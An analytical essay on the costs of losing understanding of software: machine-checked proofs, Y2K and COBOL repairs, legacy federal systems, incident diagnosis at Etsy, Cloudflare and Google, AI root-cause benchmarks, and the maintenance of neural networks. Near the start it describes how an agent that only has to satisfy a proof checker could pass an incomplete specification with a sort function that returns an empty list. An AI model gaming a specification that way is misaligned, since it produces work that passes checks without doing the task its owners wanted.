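Automated proving is improving quickly, though the results are hard to compare. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a model small enough for a company to run on its own computers to prove 52 per cent of 660 seL4 theorems. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) cites a 94 per cent success rate for the Aleph prover agent on a different set of software proofs. The same paper puts the number of proof goals in seL4 at about 70,000,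 so a 6 per cent failure rate would leave about 4,200 for people to prove.

Nobody has to understand a machine-written proof to rely on it, because a checker can confirm every step. Nobody has to read the code either, as long as the specification says everything that matters. But it is easy to leave something out. Suppose that a specification for a sorting function says only that the result must be in ascending order. This program meets it:

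```
def sort(items):
    return []
```

An empty list contains nothing out of order, so the proof would be valid. The specification also has to require that the result contain the same items as the input. A person writing the function would assume this, but an agent that only has to satisfy the checker might not.

The seL4 team also learned from writing its proof. In one case, knowing the invariants let the team replace a change of about 20 lines with a single line. If a model writes the proof, the owner gets the same guarantee, but no person gains that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues trained their model to explain each step in English, which may help, but Isabelle checks only the proof, so an explanation can be wrong even when the proof is right.

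## What lost understanding cost in Y2K repairs and COBOL systems

An organization can run a program for decades without anyone understanding it, so long as nobody has to change it. The arrival of the year 2000 (Y2K) and the surge in American unemployment claims in March 2020 forced many organizations to change old programs in a hurry. These events give some idea of what it costs to recover lost understanding, although they involved other costs too.

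### The two-digit year

Many of the programs were in COBOL, a language for business software that dates from 1959. This invented example works out a person's age:

```
BIRTH-YEAR      PIC 99.
CURRENT-YEAR    PIC 99.
AGE             PIC 99.

SUBTRACT BIRTH-YEAR FROM CURRENT-YEAR GIVING AGE.
```

In COBOL, "PIC 99" means that a number has two digits and no minus sign. In 1999 the program correctly calculates the age of somebody born in 1960 as 99 − 60 = 39. In 2000 it calculates 00 − 60 = −60, drops the minus sign and stores 60 instead of 40. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* describes the same error, and adds that the result depends on the programming language. Somebody born in 1935 becomes 35 instead of 65, and may not get a pension.

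Leaving the "19" out of years saved two characters per date. Three shortened dates freed six of the 80 characters on a punched card, or 7.5 per cent. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a report for the US Commerce Department, traces the Y2K problem to a time when computer memory was expensive.

Storing years as two digits was technical debt, and at first it was probably sensible. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a dollar saved in 1965 was worth about $28 by 2000, so the owner came out ahead if the repair cost less than 28 times the original saving. But programmers kept using two digits after storage became cheap. By 1990, omitting the same digits that had saved a dollar's worth of storage in 1965 saved far less, and each dollar saved in 1990 was worth only $2.59 by 2000.

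### Finding the dates

The repair had four stages. An organization first listed its programs and equipment. Programmers then searched each program for every place where it stored dates, compared them or used them in calculations, and identified the other programs it exchanged dates with. Next they changed the code. Finally they tested each program with dates after 1999, together with the programs connected to it.

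The change itself could be small. Programmers could lengthen every year to four digits and convert the stored records. Or they could leave the records alone and add a rule, for instance that 00 to 29 mean 2000 to 2029. The program then gets the right age, but somebody has to change the rule before 2030.

Finding the code that needed fixing was harder. The New York Review of Books called the task "huge and tedious" because so many kinds of programs contained date fields in so many obscure forms. Even counting the code took a long time. According to FindLaw, the estimate of code to examine worldwide rose from 700 billion lines in the summer of 1998 to over 1.2 trillion in early 1999 because many organizations had only just finished counting.

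Legible code would have made the analysis quicker. A programmer who searches the example for "YEAR" finds the calculation immediately, but would miss it if the fields had names like "WS-7", or if the year were the first two digits of a policy number. If all of a company's programs had used one shared function to calculate ages, a programmer could have corrected it once. Still, the SUBTRACT line is about as readable as code can be, and it doesn't show that the years have only two digits.

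A rough calculation suggests that programmers had little time to understand most of the code. If the world spent $500 billion on 1.2 trillion lines, that is about 42 cents a line, enough for 12 seconds of work by a programmer who costs $1,000 a day. Both totals are unreliable, but nobody can work out what an unfamiliar program does at that speed. Teams probably relied on automatic searches and read closely only the code that handled dates.

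### What the repairs cost

Brown and Campbell put American Y2K spending at about $100 billion, or $365 per resident, but say the total is difficult to estimate. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says* gives $114 billion for 1995 to 2001, including $10 billion spent by the federal government. Worldwide estimates are rougher. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), the economist John Quiggin cites a figure of up to $500 billion, while The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) says the cost was approaching £400 billion (over $600 billion at the time).

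These totals include new equipment as well as repairs. Brown and Campbell note that some of the spending may have gone to purchases that organizations would have made later anyway.

### Did the spending prevent failures?

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Quiggin argues that most of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted and that organizations should have waited for most systems to fail before repairing them, an approach called "fix on failure". Over 70 per cent of companies in American surveys had Y2K faults before the new year, and the public noticed almost none of them.

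Quiggin is also too confident in arguing that, because nobody reported a critical failure in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was zero. He relies on a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 35 per cent of failures would occur during 1999 and 65 per cent later. If one critical failure was expected in 1999, there was still a 37 per cent chance of seeing none, and about two more would have been expected afterwards. Organizations were also repairing their systems throughout 1999, so the absence of failures may partly reflect the repairs. Neither side was disinterested, since Quiggin had been a public sceptic beforehand and the officials who defended the programmes had run them.

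The best evidence of waste comes from countries that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Eastern Europe largely ignored the problem, yet neither had serious trouble. The CFO replies that poorer countries depended less on computers, and that large companies in Italy and Spain did prepare. The often-repeated claim that Italy's government spent only £1.6 million is misleading, according to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, because that sum covered only the running costs of its coordinating body. (Britain spent an estimated £20 billion.)

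These replies explain some of the difference but probably not all of it. Cult Education Institute's *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse* quotes Maggie Parent, who worked on Y2K for an international group of banks, as saying, "We expected there to be some significant blowouts." Much of the spending was probably unnecessary, especially on systems that could have failed for a day without much harm. That is harder to argue for banks and power companies, where a failure could have spread.

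Legibility matters on either view. An owner who can't tell which programs handle dates has to check all of them, so lost understanding caused some of the waste. Fixing programs only after they fail is also much safer when somebody can find the fault within an hour. But nobody can say what share of the $100 billion lost understanding accounts for.

### Old systems in the US government

Many COBOL systems survived Y2K and are still running. *Information Technology* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, reviewed 69 old federal systems and identified the 11 most in need of replacement. Those 11 are between 23 and 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. That figure includes costs that even a perfectly legible system would have.

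Eight of the 11 systems use outdated languages such as COBOL, partly because GAO gave systems points for age and for outdated languages when choosing them. About half of all 69 systems use such languages.

A system's code can be much older than its hardware. Two of the 11 are tax systems over 50 years old that run on computers no more than a year old. The problems IRS officials cite are business rules written directly into the code of one of them, a shrinking supply of skilled staff, and the effort needed to add features. By contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency's radiation monitoring system has 16-year-old hardware that its makers no longer support, but doesn't use an outdated language.

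A Defense Department system for managing contracts dates from 1964. Its developers and technical experts are over 60 on average, and officials say new ones are hard to find and take a long time to learn the system. The department planned to retire it in 2002, but the replacement failed, and nobody funded a new plan in 2015. GAO's Kevin Walsh said in a GAO (2025) podcast that the government has kept putting off the problem across federal systems in general.

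The delay may not be irrational. For three of the systems, GAO gives the agencies' estimates of both the cost of replacement and the yearly saving:

| System | Cost of replacement | Yearly saving | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contracts | $60–90 million | $0.87–2.6 million | 23–103 years |
| Biometric identity checks | $630 million | $24 million | 26 years |
| Control of dams and power plants | $6.7 million | $0.75 million | 9 years |

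At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the first two never recover their cost and the third takes about 20 years. But the savings figures omit a lot. The Defense figure counts only the removal of some supporting applications, not faster changes or a lower risk of failure. If those are the main benefits, an agency that looks only at its budget will keep postponing the work.

### The unemployment surge of 2020

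When the pandemic closed businesses, states had to process record numbers of unemployment claims under new rules. In *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, Navarrete (2026) compared 28 states whose benefit systems used COBOL with 22 that had switched to newer languages. He tested whether credit and debit card spending, measured relative to January 2020, fell further in the COBOL states after 13 March.

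It fell 4.1 percentage points further. But COBOL states were also more likely to vote Democratic, and people there were more cautious about the virus. After Navarrete adjusted for the Republican share of the 2016 vote, the difference was 2.8 points. With further adjustments, it was between 2.4 and 2.8. He estimates that the additional 2.8-point fall cost at least $40 billion from April to July 2020.

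One rough adjustment for politics removed about a third of the effect, so a better measure of caution might remove more. The recorded delays also look too small to explain the rest. The share of first payments that arrived over 70 days late rose by 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states. If a fifth of workers claimed benefits, the extra delays affected about 0.4 per cent of workers. Gelman, Orlando and Patki (2024), in *The Impact of Government Transfer Payment Frequency on Consumption*, found that people whose benefits were late cut spending by about half their lost income. At that rate, the extra delays would reduce total spending by around 0.2 per cent, before any effect on other people's incomes. Navarrete points out that his data miss people who took weeks to file a claim or gave up, but there would have to be very many of them to make up the difference.

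He also acknowledges that COBOL is a proxy for old systems in general, which might also have poor websites. Some of the remedies he suggests, such as easier password resets and forms that work on a phone, have nothing to do with whether programmers can read the code.

Two other details in the paper are better evidence about legibility. First, before the pandemic, COBOL states had a smaller share of very late payments than the others, so the old systems did well until they had to handle a flood of claims and new rules. Fowler's account of technical debt predicts this, since flaws in code create extra work only when somebody has to work with it. Second, policymakers would have preferred to raise benefits as a share of each person's former wage, but they expected that adding this to the states' systems would take too long. They chose a flat $600 a week instead, which gave most recipients more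 than their old jobs had paid.

### Which problems would legible code have cured?

| Cause | Example | Would legible code have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Code that is hard to follow | business rules scattered through a tax system | yes |
| Retiring staff | the Defense Department's contract system | partly |
| Old hardware | 23-year-old equipment controlling dams | no |
| Deferred spending | the replacement that nobody funded in 2015 | only by making the work cheaper |

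The benefit of legible code is least clear when programmers retire. A newcomer learns a well-organized program sooner but still has to know COBOL, and cleaner code doesn't increase the number of people who do. If Naur is right that a program's makers hold much of its theory in their heads, the Defense Department could lose less by having its experts work alongside their successors for a few years than by improving the code.

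An organization can also recover its understanding of its systems and then lose it again. Agencies had to list their systems for Y2K, but by 2025 GAO said the extent of old technology in the government was unknown. According to CGI's *Modernizing federal enterprise*, a bill introduced in April 2026 would require agencies to make such a list.

### Recovering understanding with AI

Language models might make it much cheaper to explain old code or translate it into a modern language, but the evidence from federal agencies is still thin. In 2024 a technical study recommended automatic translation for the Defense Department's contract system. The department began a trial, but in 2025 it could not say when the resulting plan would be ready. An IRS employee told Government Executive (2026) that managers were "shoving AI at us" but that staff did not yet have the right tools to convert old systems.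 This is one person's opinion at an agency that was losing staff, though it doesn't come from a company selling the tools. The IRS uses AI widely, with 126 applications by June 2025, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls on it to address gaps in its staff's skills.

If such AI tools work well, they weaken the case for making systems legible early. Suppose a hypothetical system would take 100 days to document today. The documentation would save ten days a year for 20 years, then spare the owner 300 days of working out what the system does before replacing it. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the yearly savings are worth 89 days today and the 300 days are worth 45, a total of 134, so the documentation is worthwhile. If AI cuts the 300 days to 30, the total falls to 94, and the documentation is no longer worthwhile unless AI also makes it quicker to write.

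Converting COBOL into Java line by line solves the shortage of COBOL programmers but not the main difficulty, because the rules stay as scattered as before. A model's explanation of the code has limits too. Suppose a payroll program exempts one group of workers from a deduction because of a 1974 union agreement. A model can describe the exemption exactly, but the code doesn't show whether the agreement still applies.

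The owner in the example can spend 30 days on recovery because nothing is urgent. But in March 2020, states needed to change their systems within weeks as claims surged. A state that began studying its code then would have been late even with good tools.

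## How incident responders diagnose systems they partly understand

Engineers who restore a failed online service usually have minutes or hours to find a fault in a system that nobody knows completely, which is even less time than the states had in March 2020. Their work gives some idea of how much it helps to understand a system in an emergency.

### What engineers can see of a running system

In March 2017, David Woods and other researchers at Ohio State University held a workshop in New York with engineers from the online marketplace Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX. Each company chose an incident to present. The group, called SNAFUcatchers, reported on the workshop in *Winter storm STELLA*.

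The SNAFUcatchers start from the fact that nobody sees or touches running software directly. They draw a "line of representation", made of screens and keyboards, between the people above it and the software below. Engineers look at graphs, logs (the records that programs write as they run) and the results of typed commands, and infer everything else from a mental model, their working picture of how the system behaves. Each engineer's model is incomplete, contains mistakes and goes out of date as colleagues change the system.

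In one of the workshop's three incidents, a main server became so slow that a command to list files took minutes. Engineers found nothing wrong with it or with the other servers. They switched to a backup server, which worked at first but then slowed down too. The cause was Logstash, a separate program that collected the server's logs. It had fallen behind, and the messages waiting for it had filled the server's buffer. The server logged every command an engineer typed, so each command waited until the attempt to log it timed out. The engineers' diagnostic commands therefore made the problem worse. They considered a cause outside the server only late in the response. The server started normally once they had stopped Logstash.

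The SNAFUcatchers call this kind of weakness dark debt. It arises from interactions between distant parts of a system, and nobody recognizes it until it causes trouble. Tidying the code of any one program would not have revealed this one, though a diagram of which programs wait for which others might have. The category may be too broad, because it includes Knight Capital's loss, even though somebody could have found Knight's dead code in advance.

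Nobody at the workshop measured how accurate anyone's mental model was. The companies also chose incidents that their engineers had handled successfully, so there were no failed responses to compare them with. Still, the general claim is hard to dispute for a system that hundreds of people change every week. If it is right, legibility can't give responders a complete model, but it could help them correct a wrong one faster. One participant said the group was skilled at updating its model efficiently rather than at having a good one.

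### An outage at Etsy

*Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (Allspaw, 2015) examines how engineers at Etsy corrected their understanding of the system during one outage. A blog summary of the thesis, *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), gives the timeline. At 1:06 p.m. on 4 December 2014, during the holiday shopping season, people began reporting that the personalized homepage was showing everyone the same popular items. At 1:18 the engineers noticed that a request for the page's sidebar had become much slower. By 1:32 they had traced the errors to one closed shop, and at 1:36 they found that a post on Etsy's blog linked to it.

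Etsy's software normally saved the shop data it requested and reused it. It did not save errors, so it requested the closed shop's data again every time somebody loaded the page. The engineers unpublished the post, and by 2:15 the sidebar was back without its blog section.

Allspaw used process tracing to reconstruct what the eight engineers had been thinking. He compared their chat messages with records of the graphs they had opened, the alerts they had received and the code they had changed, then used such records to prompt their memories in interviews. He found that they first looked for a recent software change that might explain the problem. When none fitted, they considered anything else that might be involved. They chose which idea to pursue by whether it resembled a recent incident or an earlier one that had been hard to diagnose. When they changed code, they trusted a colleague's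 review more than automated tests, and twice they did not wait for the tests to finish.

These rules let people repair a system without understanding all of it. The engineers proposed five explanations and checked each against the data, so a wrong guess delayed them by only a few minutes. But this was one outage at one company, and people who diagnose a failure by its resemblance to a past incident can be misled when the two have different causes.

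### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually detailed account of its worst outage since 2019 on the day it happened.

One of Cloudflare's programs scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. It relies on a "feature file", a list of the traits to consider, which another program rebuilds every five minutes from a database. The query that fetched the list was roughly like this:

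```
SELECT name FROM columns
WHERE table = 'features'
```

At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing the database's permissions so that users could see a second set of tables. The query did not specify which set it wanted. If the list had contained only "browser" and "country", the query would have returned two rows before the change and four afterwards. The real file grew past a limit of 200 features, and the software that read it crashed. (Cloudflare says that the file doubled in size, but also that it normally used about 60 features, which would have had to more than triple to pass the limit.)

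| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic begins to fail |
| 11:32 | Engineers start investigating, mainly Workers KV, a storage service |
| 13:05 | They switch Workers KV and a login service to an older version of the traffic software, which reduces the errors |
| 13:37 | They are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop the creation of new files and successfully test an old one |
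| 14:30 | The old file is in place everywhere and most traffic is normal |
| 17:06 | All services work again |

Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack that was flooding the network with traffic. The permission change was reaching the database gradually, so the query, which ran every five minutes, produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part and a good file when it ran on an old one. The whole network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's status page also went down, by coincidence. Because it ran on another company's equipment, it looked as if somebody was attacking both. There had also been a series of large attacks on the internet shortly before, which engineers mentioned in the incident chat.

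Cloudflare does not say which evidence changed its responders' minds. Eventually every part of the database was producing bad files and the errors stopped fluctuating, which removed one reason to suspect an attack. An outside analysis, ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare outage analysis November 18 2025* (2025), found that visitors were receiving error messages that pointed to failing servers, not a broken connection. These errors alone would not have ruled out an attack, since a flood of traffic can also make servers fail.

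Cloudflare doesn't say how much time its engineers lost to the attack theory, but it was at most 125 minutes, the time from the start of their investigation until they were confident of the cause. The outage lasted 182 minutes before most traffic recovered. The engineers spent some of the 125 minutes on Workers KV, which was affected by the fault but hadn't caused it. If they had known the cause when they began investigating at 11:32, and the repair had still taken 53 minutes, most traffic would have recovered by 12:25.

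More readable code would probably not have saved those two hours. The query is as easy to read as the COBOL subtraction that failed in 2000, but in both cases the dangerous assumption was not written in the code. A better error message might have helped more. The crashing software reported only that an operation had returned an error. A message such as "feature file has more than 200 features" would have taken minutes to write and pointed any engineer who saw it to the right file.

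### Does understanding shorten recovery?

No published study seems to isolate the effect of legibility on recovery time. To do so, researchers would need to compare similar failures in systems that differ in how easy they are to understand but have the same monitoring, staff and size.

Courtney Nash argues against relying on average recovery time, which a company might otherwise use to check whether making a system more legible helped. Nash founded the Verica Open Incident Database, which covers nearly 10,000 incidents at just under 600 companies, according to the reliability company Verica. One problem, Nash writes in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, is that people have to decide when an incident started and ended. Cloudflare's own account gives both 11:20 and 11:28 as the start, and the end could be 14:30 or 17:06, so the outage lasted between three and almost six hours. A team that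 managers judge by its recovery time has a reason to pick the shorter figure. De Vesine and Luck, of the monitoring company Datadog, warn that such measures create perverse incentives.

Another problem is that most incidents are short but a few are very long. InfoQ reports that companies in the database resolved 53 per cent of incidents within two hours, as far as outsiders could tell. Nash simulated shortening every incident at a company by 10 per cent, and the average duration often fell by much more than that or did not fall at all. Davidovič had earlier reached a similar conclusion at Google in *Incident Metrics in SRE*.

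The break-even condition depends on the average cost of an incident, because the yearly loss is the number of incidents multiplied by that average, however uneven the costs are. Nash therefore goes too far in calling the average meaningless. But a company needs many incidents to measure the average cost, and duration is a poor substitute for cost, since Verica found no correlation between an incident's duration and its severity.

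*Measuring Incident Duration* uses another simulation to estimate how many incidents a company would need. It assumes a typical duration of about 70 minutes and replaces the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which very long incidents distort less:

| Real reduction in duration | Incidents before and after the change | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 each | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 each | 47% |
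| 10% | 4,000 each | 96% |
| 25% | 100 each | 36% |
| 50% | 100 each | 98% |

On the same assumptions, a company would need about 500 incidents before and 500 after to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a reduction of one fifth. At 100 incidents a year, collecting them would take a decade, and much else at the company would change in that time. The three companies in Google's analysis had between 103 and 609 incidents in 2019, according to slides published by USENIX. Researchers could pool data from many companies, but they would then have to separate the effect of legibility from the effects of other differences between the companies.

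The average length of incidents can rise when a system improves. Suppose a company has eight incidents of 30 minutes and two of five hours, an average of 84 minutes. If legible code prevents the eight short ones, the average rises to 300 minutes, although total downtime falls from 14 hours to 10.

Nash would rather record how many people and teams had to help with an incident, and where their mental models were wrong. In a recording that Nash played, the engineer Fong-Jones describes a company whose only expert on Kafka, a system for passing data between programs, had left. Others took over and began moving the data to a new kind of storage, and "a bunch of incidents" followed. The incidents look like an effect of cognitive debt, but moving data to new storage can cause incidents even when the expert stays.

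### Restoring service without understanding it

Many engineers would say that responders don't need to understand a fault to end an outage. Monitoring tells them which part is failing, and they can send traffic to healthy machines or roll back to the previous version, then look for the cause. Chan and Cooper (2020) examined 20 incidents and interviewed the first responders for *Debugging Incidents in Google's Distributed Systems*, and found that Google's engineers work this way. In one incident, an engineer limited the damage in under 20 minutes by having traffic directed away from the failing locations. She afterwards found the new line of code that was crashing the service and rolled it back.

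This is strong evidence that good tools can replace a lot of understanding during an outage. At Cloudflare, too, switching to older software reduced the errors half an hour before the engineers were confident of the cause. The switch did not end the outage because the older software read the same bad file, and spare machines did not help because Cloudflare had sent the file to all of them. The final repair was also a rollback, but the engineers had to know which file to restore. They also had to stop the program producing the bad files, or a new one could have replaced the good file within five minutes.

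Rolling back can do harm when the old version is faulty, as it did at Knight Capital. Other quick fixes can go wrong if the person applying them misunderstands the tools. In another of the Google incidents, an engineer trying to add capacity to a service accidentally removed one of its servers, and errors increased elsewhere.

Monitoring can fail along with the system it monitors. In another STELLA case, an attempt to set up one test server installed an incompatible version of Apache, a program that delivers web pages, across a company's servers. Some of the monitoring tools also needed Apache, so the engineers lost them just as the site was slowing down. The site stayed online because automatic updates happened to be broken on a few servers, which kept running the old version.

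Restoring a service also doesn't repair its data. Suppose a shop's software charges some customers tax twice for three days. A rollback takes five minutes, but somebody still has to work out which orders were wrong and whether the error has reached the accounts. Chan and Cooper left out incidents involving incorrect data, so their study can't show how well Google's approach works for such incidents.

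### AI agents as diagnosticians

An AI agent can read far more logs than a person can during an outage, and recent tests measure how often agents find the cause. OpenRCA is a set of 335 real failures with 68 gigabytes of logs and other records. The best early model solved about 11 per cent of the failures, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026). *DataTrace* (2026) says that even strong models solve well under half.

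Scores are higher on some newer tests. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) tested eleven models on faults in two demonstration systems, an online shop and a train-booking service. The best accuracy was 78 per cent for the shop and 68 per cent for the booking service. The tests differ, so these scores don't measure progress since OpenRCA. Each fault in Cloud-OpsBench is also a saved snapshot, so the models don't face one of the difficulties at Cloudflare, where the system kept changing while people investigated it.

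GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all the evidence needed to confirm it in 33.1 per cent of the shop cases and 29.4 per cent of the booking cases. *DataTrace* reports a similar problem with OpenRCA's successor, where a large share of correct answers lack support.

An unsupported diagnosis can still be useful if people can test it safely. If an agent had guessed at noon that Cloudflare's feature file was to blame, engineers could have tried an old copy on one machine and seen within minutes whether it worked. But an agent with the best accuracy in Lyu's tests would be wrong in more than one case in five. When the proposed remedy is hard to undo, such as deleting records or moving a whole service to another site, the diagnosis must first be judged by someone who understands the system well enough to notice what the agent didn't check.

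## Whether trained networks are cheaper to maintain than hand-written code

Some engineers who have watched companies replace readable code with neural networks report that the networks are easier to maintain. If legibility saves effort, they should be harder to maintain. Cloudflare's engineers traced their outage to one database query, which a programmer can read and correct. A neural network's behaviour depends on weights, often millions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the network's outputs match a set of examples, so there is no equivalent line to find.

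### The case for replacement

In *Software 2.0* (2017), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy treats a trained network as a new kind of program. Its source code is the set of examples plus a rough design for the network, and training turns these into the finished network. Programmers spend most of their time collecting, cleaning and labelling examples. Karpathy argues that for many real problems this is significantly easier than writing the program by hand.

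Several of his reasons concern maintenance. A typical network performs the same number of operations on every input, so it can't get stuck in an endless loop as Power Peg did at Knight Capital. Programmers can make a network faster by shrinking and retraining it, if they accept slightly worse results, whereas speeding up a large C++ program may require a redesign. They can also train two connected networks together, so that each adapts to the other.

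Drawing on projects he saw at Google, Pete Warden (2017) says in *Deep Learning is Eating Software* that one model takes much less work to improve and maintain than many modules that depend on each other. He compares replacing the modules with a model to consolidating debts into one loan with lower payments. He expects no real loss of control, because in many large systems nobody understands the whole anyway.

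That last step is doubtful. Nobody understood all of Etsy's system either, but its engineers could trace an error to one closed shop and see why the software kept requesting the shop's data. People can repair a system they only partly understand if they can follow the part that is failing.

### What shrank at Google and Tesla

The best-known figure in this debate is that Google Translate went from 500,000 lines of code to 500. Jack Clark (2017), in *Google shrinks language translation code from 500,000 to 500 lines with AI*, got the figure from Paige Bailey, who had attended a talk by Google's Jeff Dean. The publisher O'Reilly also attributes it to Dean and adds that the 500 lines used TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. The Stanford computer scientist Chris Ré, in *Theory & Systems for Weak Supervision*, cites Clark's newsletter for the figure but labels it "1000x Productivity".

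Dean's figure measures length, which is a poor guide to productivity. It leaves out TensorFlow itself, and Clark warned that the new system probably relied on Google's billions of lines of supporting code. Mike Schuster (2017), in *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*, says the project took 13.5 months to launch, not the three years Google had expected. If the team wrote only 500 lines, it averaged 37 a month, so most of its work must have been something other than writing code.

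Translate is also a poor example of a network replacing legible code. The old system already relied on statistics, and Schuster describes it as many pieces that Google had tuned somewhat independently. A single network may well be easier to maintain, but both systems were hard to follow. Scientific American reports that, according to Google's scientists, the switch reduced errors by about 60 per cent, so it was probably worthwhile whatever its effect on maintenance.

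Tesla's figure comes from a test drive that its chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed in August 2023. He said that version 11 of the company's driving software had over 300,000 lines of C++ and that version 12 had "basically none of that". The quotation in *Elon Musk's Sneak Peek at Tesla Full Self-Driving V12* shows that he was counting the control stack, the code that decided how the car should drive, so the count leaves out any code that prepares the video or trains the network.

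The replacement also took longer than the test drive might suggest. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla switched to the network for city streets first and kept hand-written rules for highways until the end of September 2024. Training is also expensive. Fortune (2024) says Musk had earmarked $10 billion for AI training and inference (running trained models) in 2024. Much of this was presumably meant to improve the cars' driving rather than maintain it, but even 1 per cent of the $10 billion would pay more than 400 programmers for a year at $1,000 a day.

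Neither Dean's figure nor Musk's shows whether the total cost of maintenance fell. Finding out would require comparing what each company spent on programmers, labelling, data and computers before and after the switch. Schuster's talk and Musk's remarks don't include that comparison.

### Changing anything changes everything

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argue that machine-learning systems are fairly quick and cheap to build but expensive to maintain, and they describe costs that line counts don't measure. All ten worked at Google. Warden's remark about a single loan was a reply to an earlier version of their paper.

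One reason is entanglement, which Sculley and colleagues sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its inputs, so a change to one input can change how the model should best use all the others.

Suppose that a delivery takes 2 minutes per mile and 5 minutes per stop. A model predicts the time from the number of stops and a distance that another team supplies. That team's software has a fault: it leaves out a one-mile detour for each stop. Training makes up for this by giving each stop a weight of 7 minutes, 5 for the stop and 2 for the missing mile. Then the other team corrects the distance. For a delivery of 10 miles with 3 stops, which really takes 35 minutes, the model predicts:

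| | Distance supplied | Calculation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 7 miles | 2 × 7 + 7 × 3 | 35 minutes |
| After it, with the old weights | 10 miles | 2 × 10 + 7 × 3 | 41 minutes |
| After it, with retraining | 10 miles | 2 × 10 + 5 × 3 | 35 minutes |

The best weight for stops falls from 7 to 5, although the stops haven't changed. Until somebody retrains the model, using the correct distance makes its predictions worse.

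A programmer could have written the same formula by hand, but one who knew about the detours would probably have added the missing miles on a separate line, which a colleague could delete once the distance was right. Nobody can tell from the number 7 alone that 2 of the 7 minutes compensate for a fault. But retraining has the advantage of removing the 2 minutes without anyone having to know why they were there, provided that somebody notices the problem and has enough new data.

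Training two networks together, as Karpathy recommends, also entangles them. They may perform better as a pair, but a team can no longer safely change one of them alone.

### Debts between models, data and users

Similar problems arise when one model depends on another. Suppose the delivery model's predictions are 10 minutes too low for rural addresses, and a second team trains a small model that adds 10 minutes to them. If the first team then fixes the error, the second team's predictions for those addresses become 10 minutes too high. Sculley and colleagues call a chain of such models a correction cascade, and warn that it can reach a point where improving any single model makes the whole system worse. They suggest giving the original model the inputs needed to distinguish the cases, or building a separate model.

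The first team may not know that the second model exists, because other teams can read a model's predictions from a log file and build on them without telling anyone. Sculley and colleagues call systems built this way undeclared consumers, and recommend access controls to reveal them.

Data can create hidden dependencies too. In one of the paper's examples, a company changes its product numbers but gives the model both the old and new numbers. A year later somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model, which still relies on them for some products, starts to fail. Ordinary programming tools can list which code depends on which, but few tools do this for data. A team can look for inputs it doesn't need by removing each in turn and testing the model again, though with 100 inputs this could take 100 extra rounds of training.

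A model in use can also influence the data it later learns from. If a bookshop's model never recommends a certain book, few people buy it, and the next round of training data makes the book look unpopular. Showing customers some books at random reduces the problem. Feedback is harder to notice when it passes through a second system. If one model picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews, improving either model changes what people click on, and therefore what the other learns.

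The code around the model also counts. Sculley and colleagues say that a mature system might be at most 5 per cent machine learning and at least 95 per cent glue code, which gets data into and out of general-purpose packages. If Translate's 500 lines were 5 per cent of the new system, the whole system would have 10,000 lines, still only a fiftieth as many as the old one. If they were 0.1 per cent, the two systems would be equally long.

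The settings for a machine-learning system can take up more lines than its code. They may have to record that one input was wrong from 14 to 17 September, that another doesn't exist before 7 October, and that a third is too slow to use alongside a fourth. Any of these lines can be wrong, so Sculley and colleagues want teams to review settings as carefully as code. They also warn against leaving abandoned experiments in a program, and cite Knight Capital, although the code at fault there, Power Peg, was a retired feature rather than an experiment.

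Sculley and colleagues argue from experience. They measure none of these costs and admit that technical debt provides no strict metric. Most of their examples involve separately chosen inputs or several linked models. A single network that learns directly from text or video can avoid correction cascades and much of the glue between modules, which supports Warden's view. But it is still vulnerable to feedback loops, undeclared consumers and changes in its data, and its parts are probably even more entangled.

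### Repairing a fault

During Musk's test drive, the car slowed down at a stop sign but didn't stop completely. Tesla's data showed that only 0.5 per cent of human drivers do, according to InsideEVs' *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, so the network had probably learned this from people. In hand-written code, the repair might look like this:

```
if at_stop_sign and not has_stopped:
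    target_speed = 0
```

A programmer would find the code for stop signs, add the rule, and test that the car stops and then moves off again.

Nobody can add a line of code to a network's weights. Karpathy says that programmers deal with a network's failures by giving it more labelled examples. If Tesla wanted 10,000 clips of complete stops from ordinary driving, it would have to search about 2 million clips of drivers at stop signs, though it could also create artificial clips. It would then have to retrain the network and test the car's driving in general, because the new weights might also make the car brake where it shouldn't.

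But one round of retraining can repair many faults. Suppose that a programmer takes two days to patch each fault in ordinary code. For a network, collecting examples takes half a day per fault, and each round of retraining and testing takes 15 days of people's time however many faults it covers:

| Faults repaired together | Hand-written code | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 days | 15.5 days |
| 10 | 20 days | 20 days |
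| 50 | 100 days | 40 days |

On these invented figures, the network is cheaper to repair if there are many faults and they can wait for the next round, and much more expensive if there is one urgent fault. The table leaves out the cost of retraining again if the first attempt fails. It also leaves out the cost of computers, which can be large. Schuster says training a translation model took about a week on roughly 100 graphics processors.

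A team can instead add a hand-written rule outside the network, such as one that overrides it at stop signs. Such a rule is quick to write and easy to read, but after adding a few hundred of them the team would again be maintaining a large program, as well as the network.

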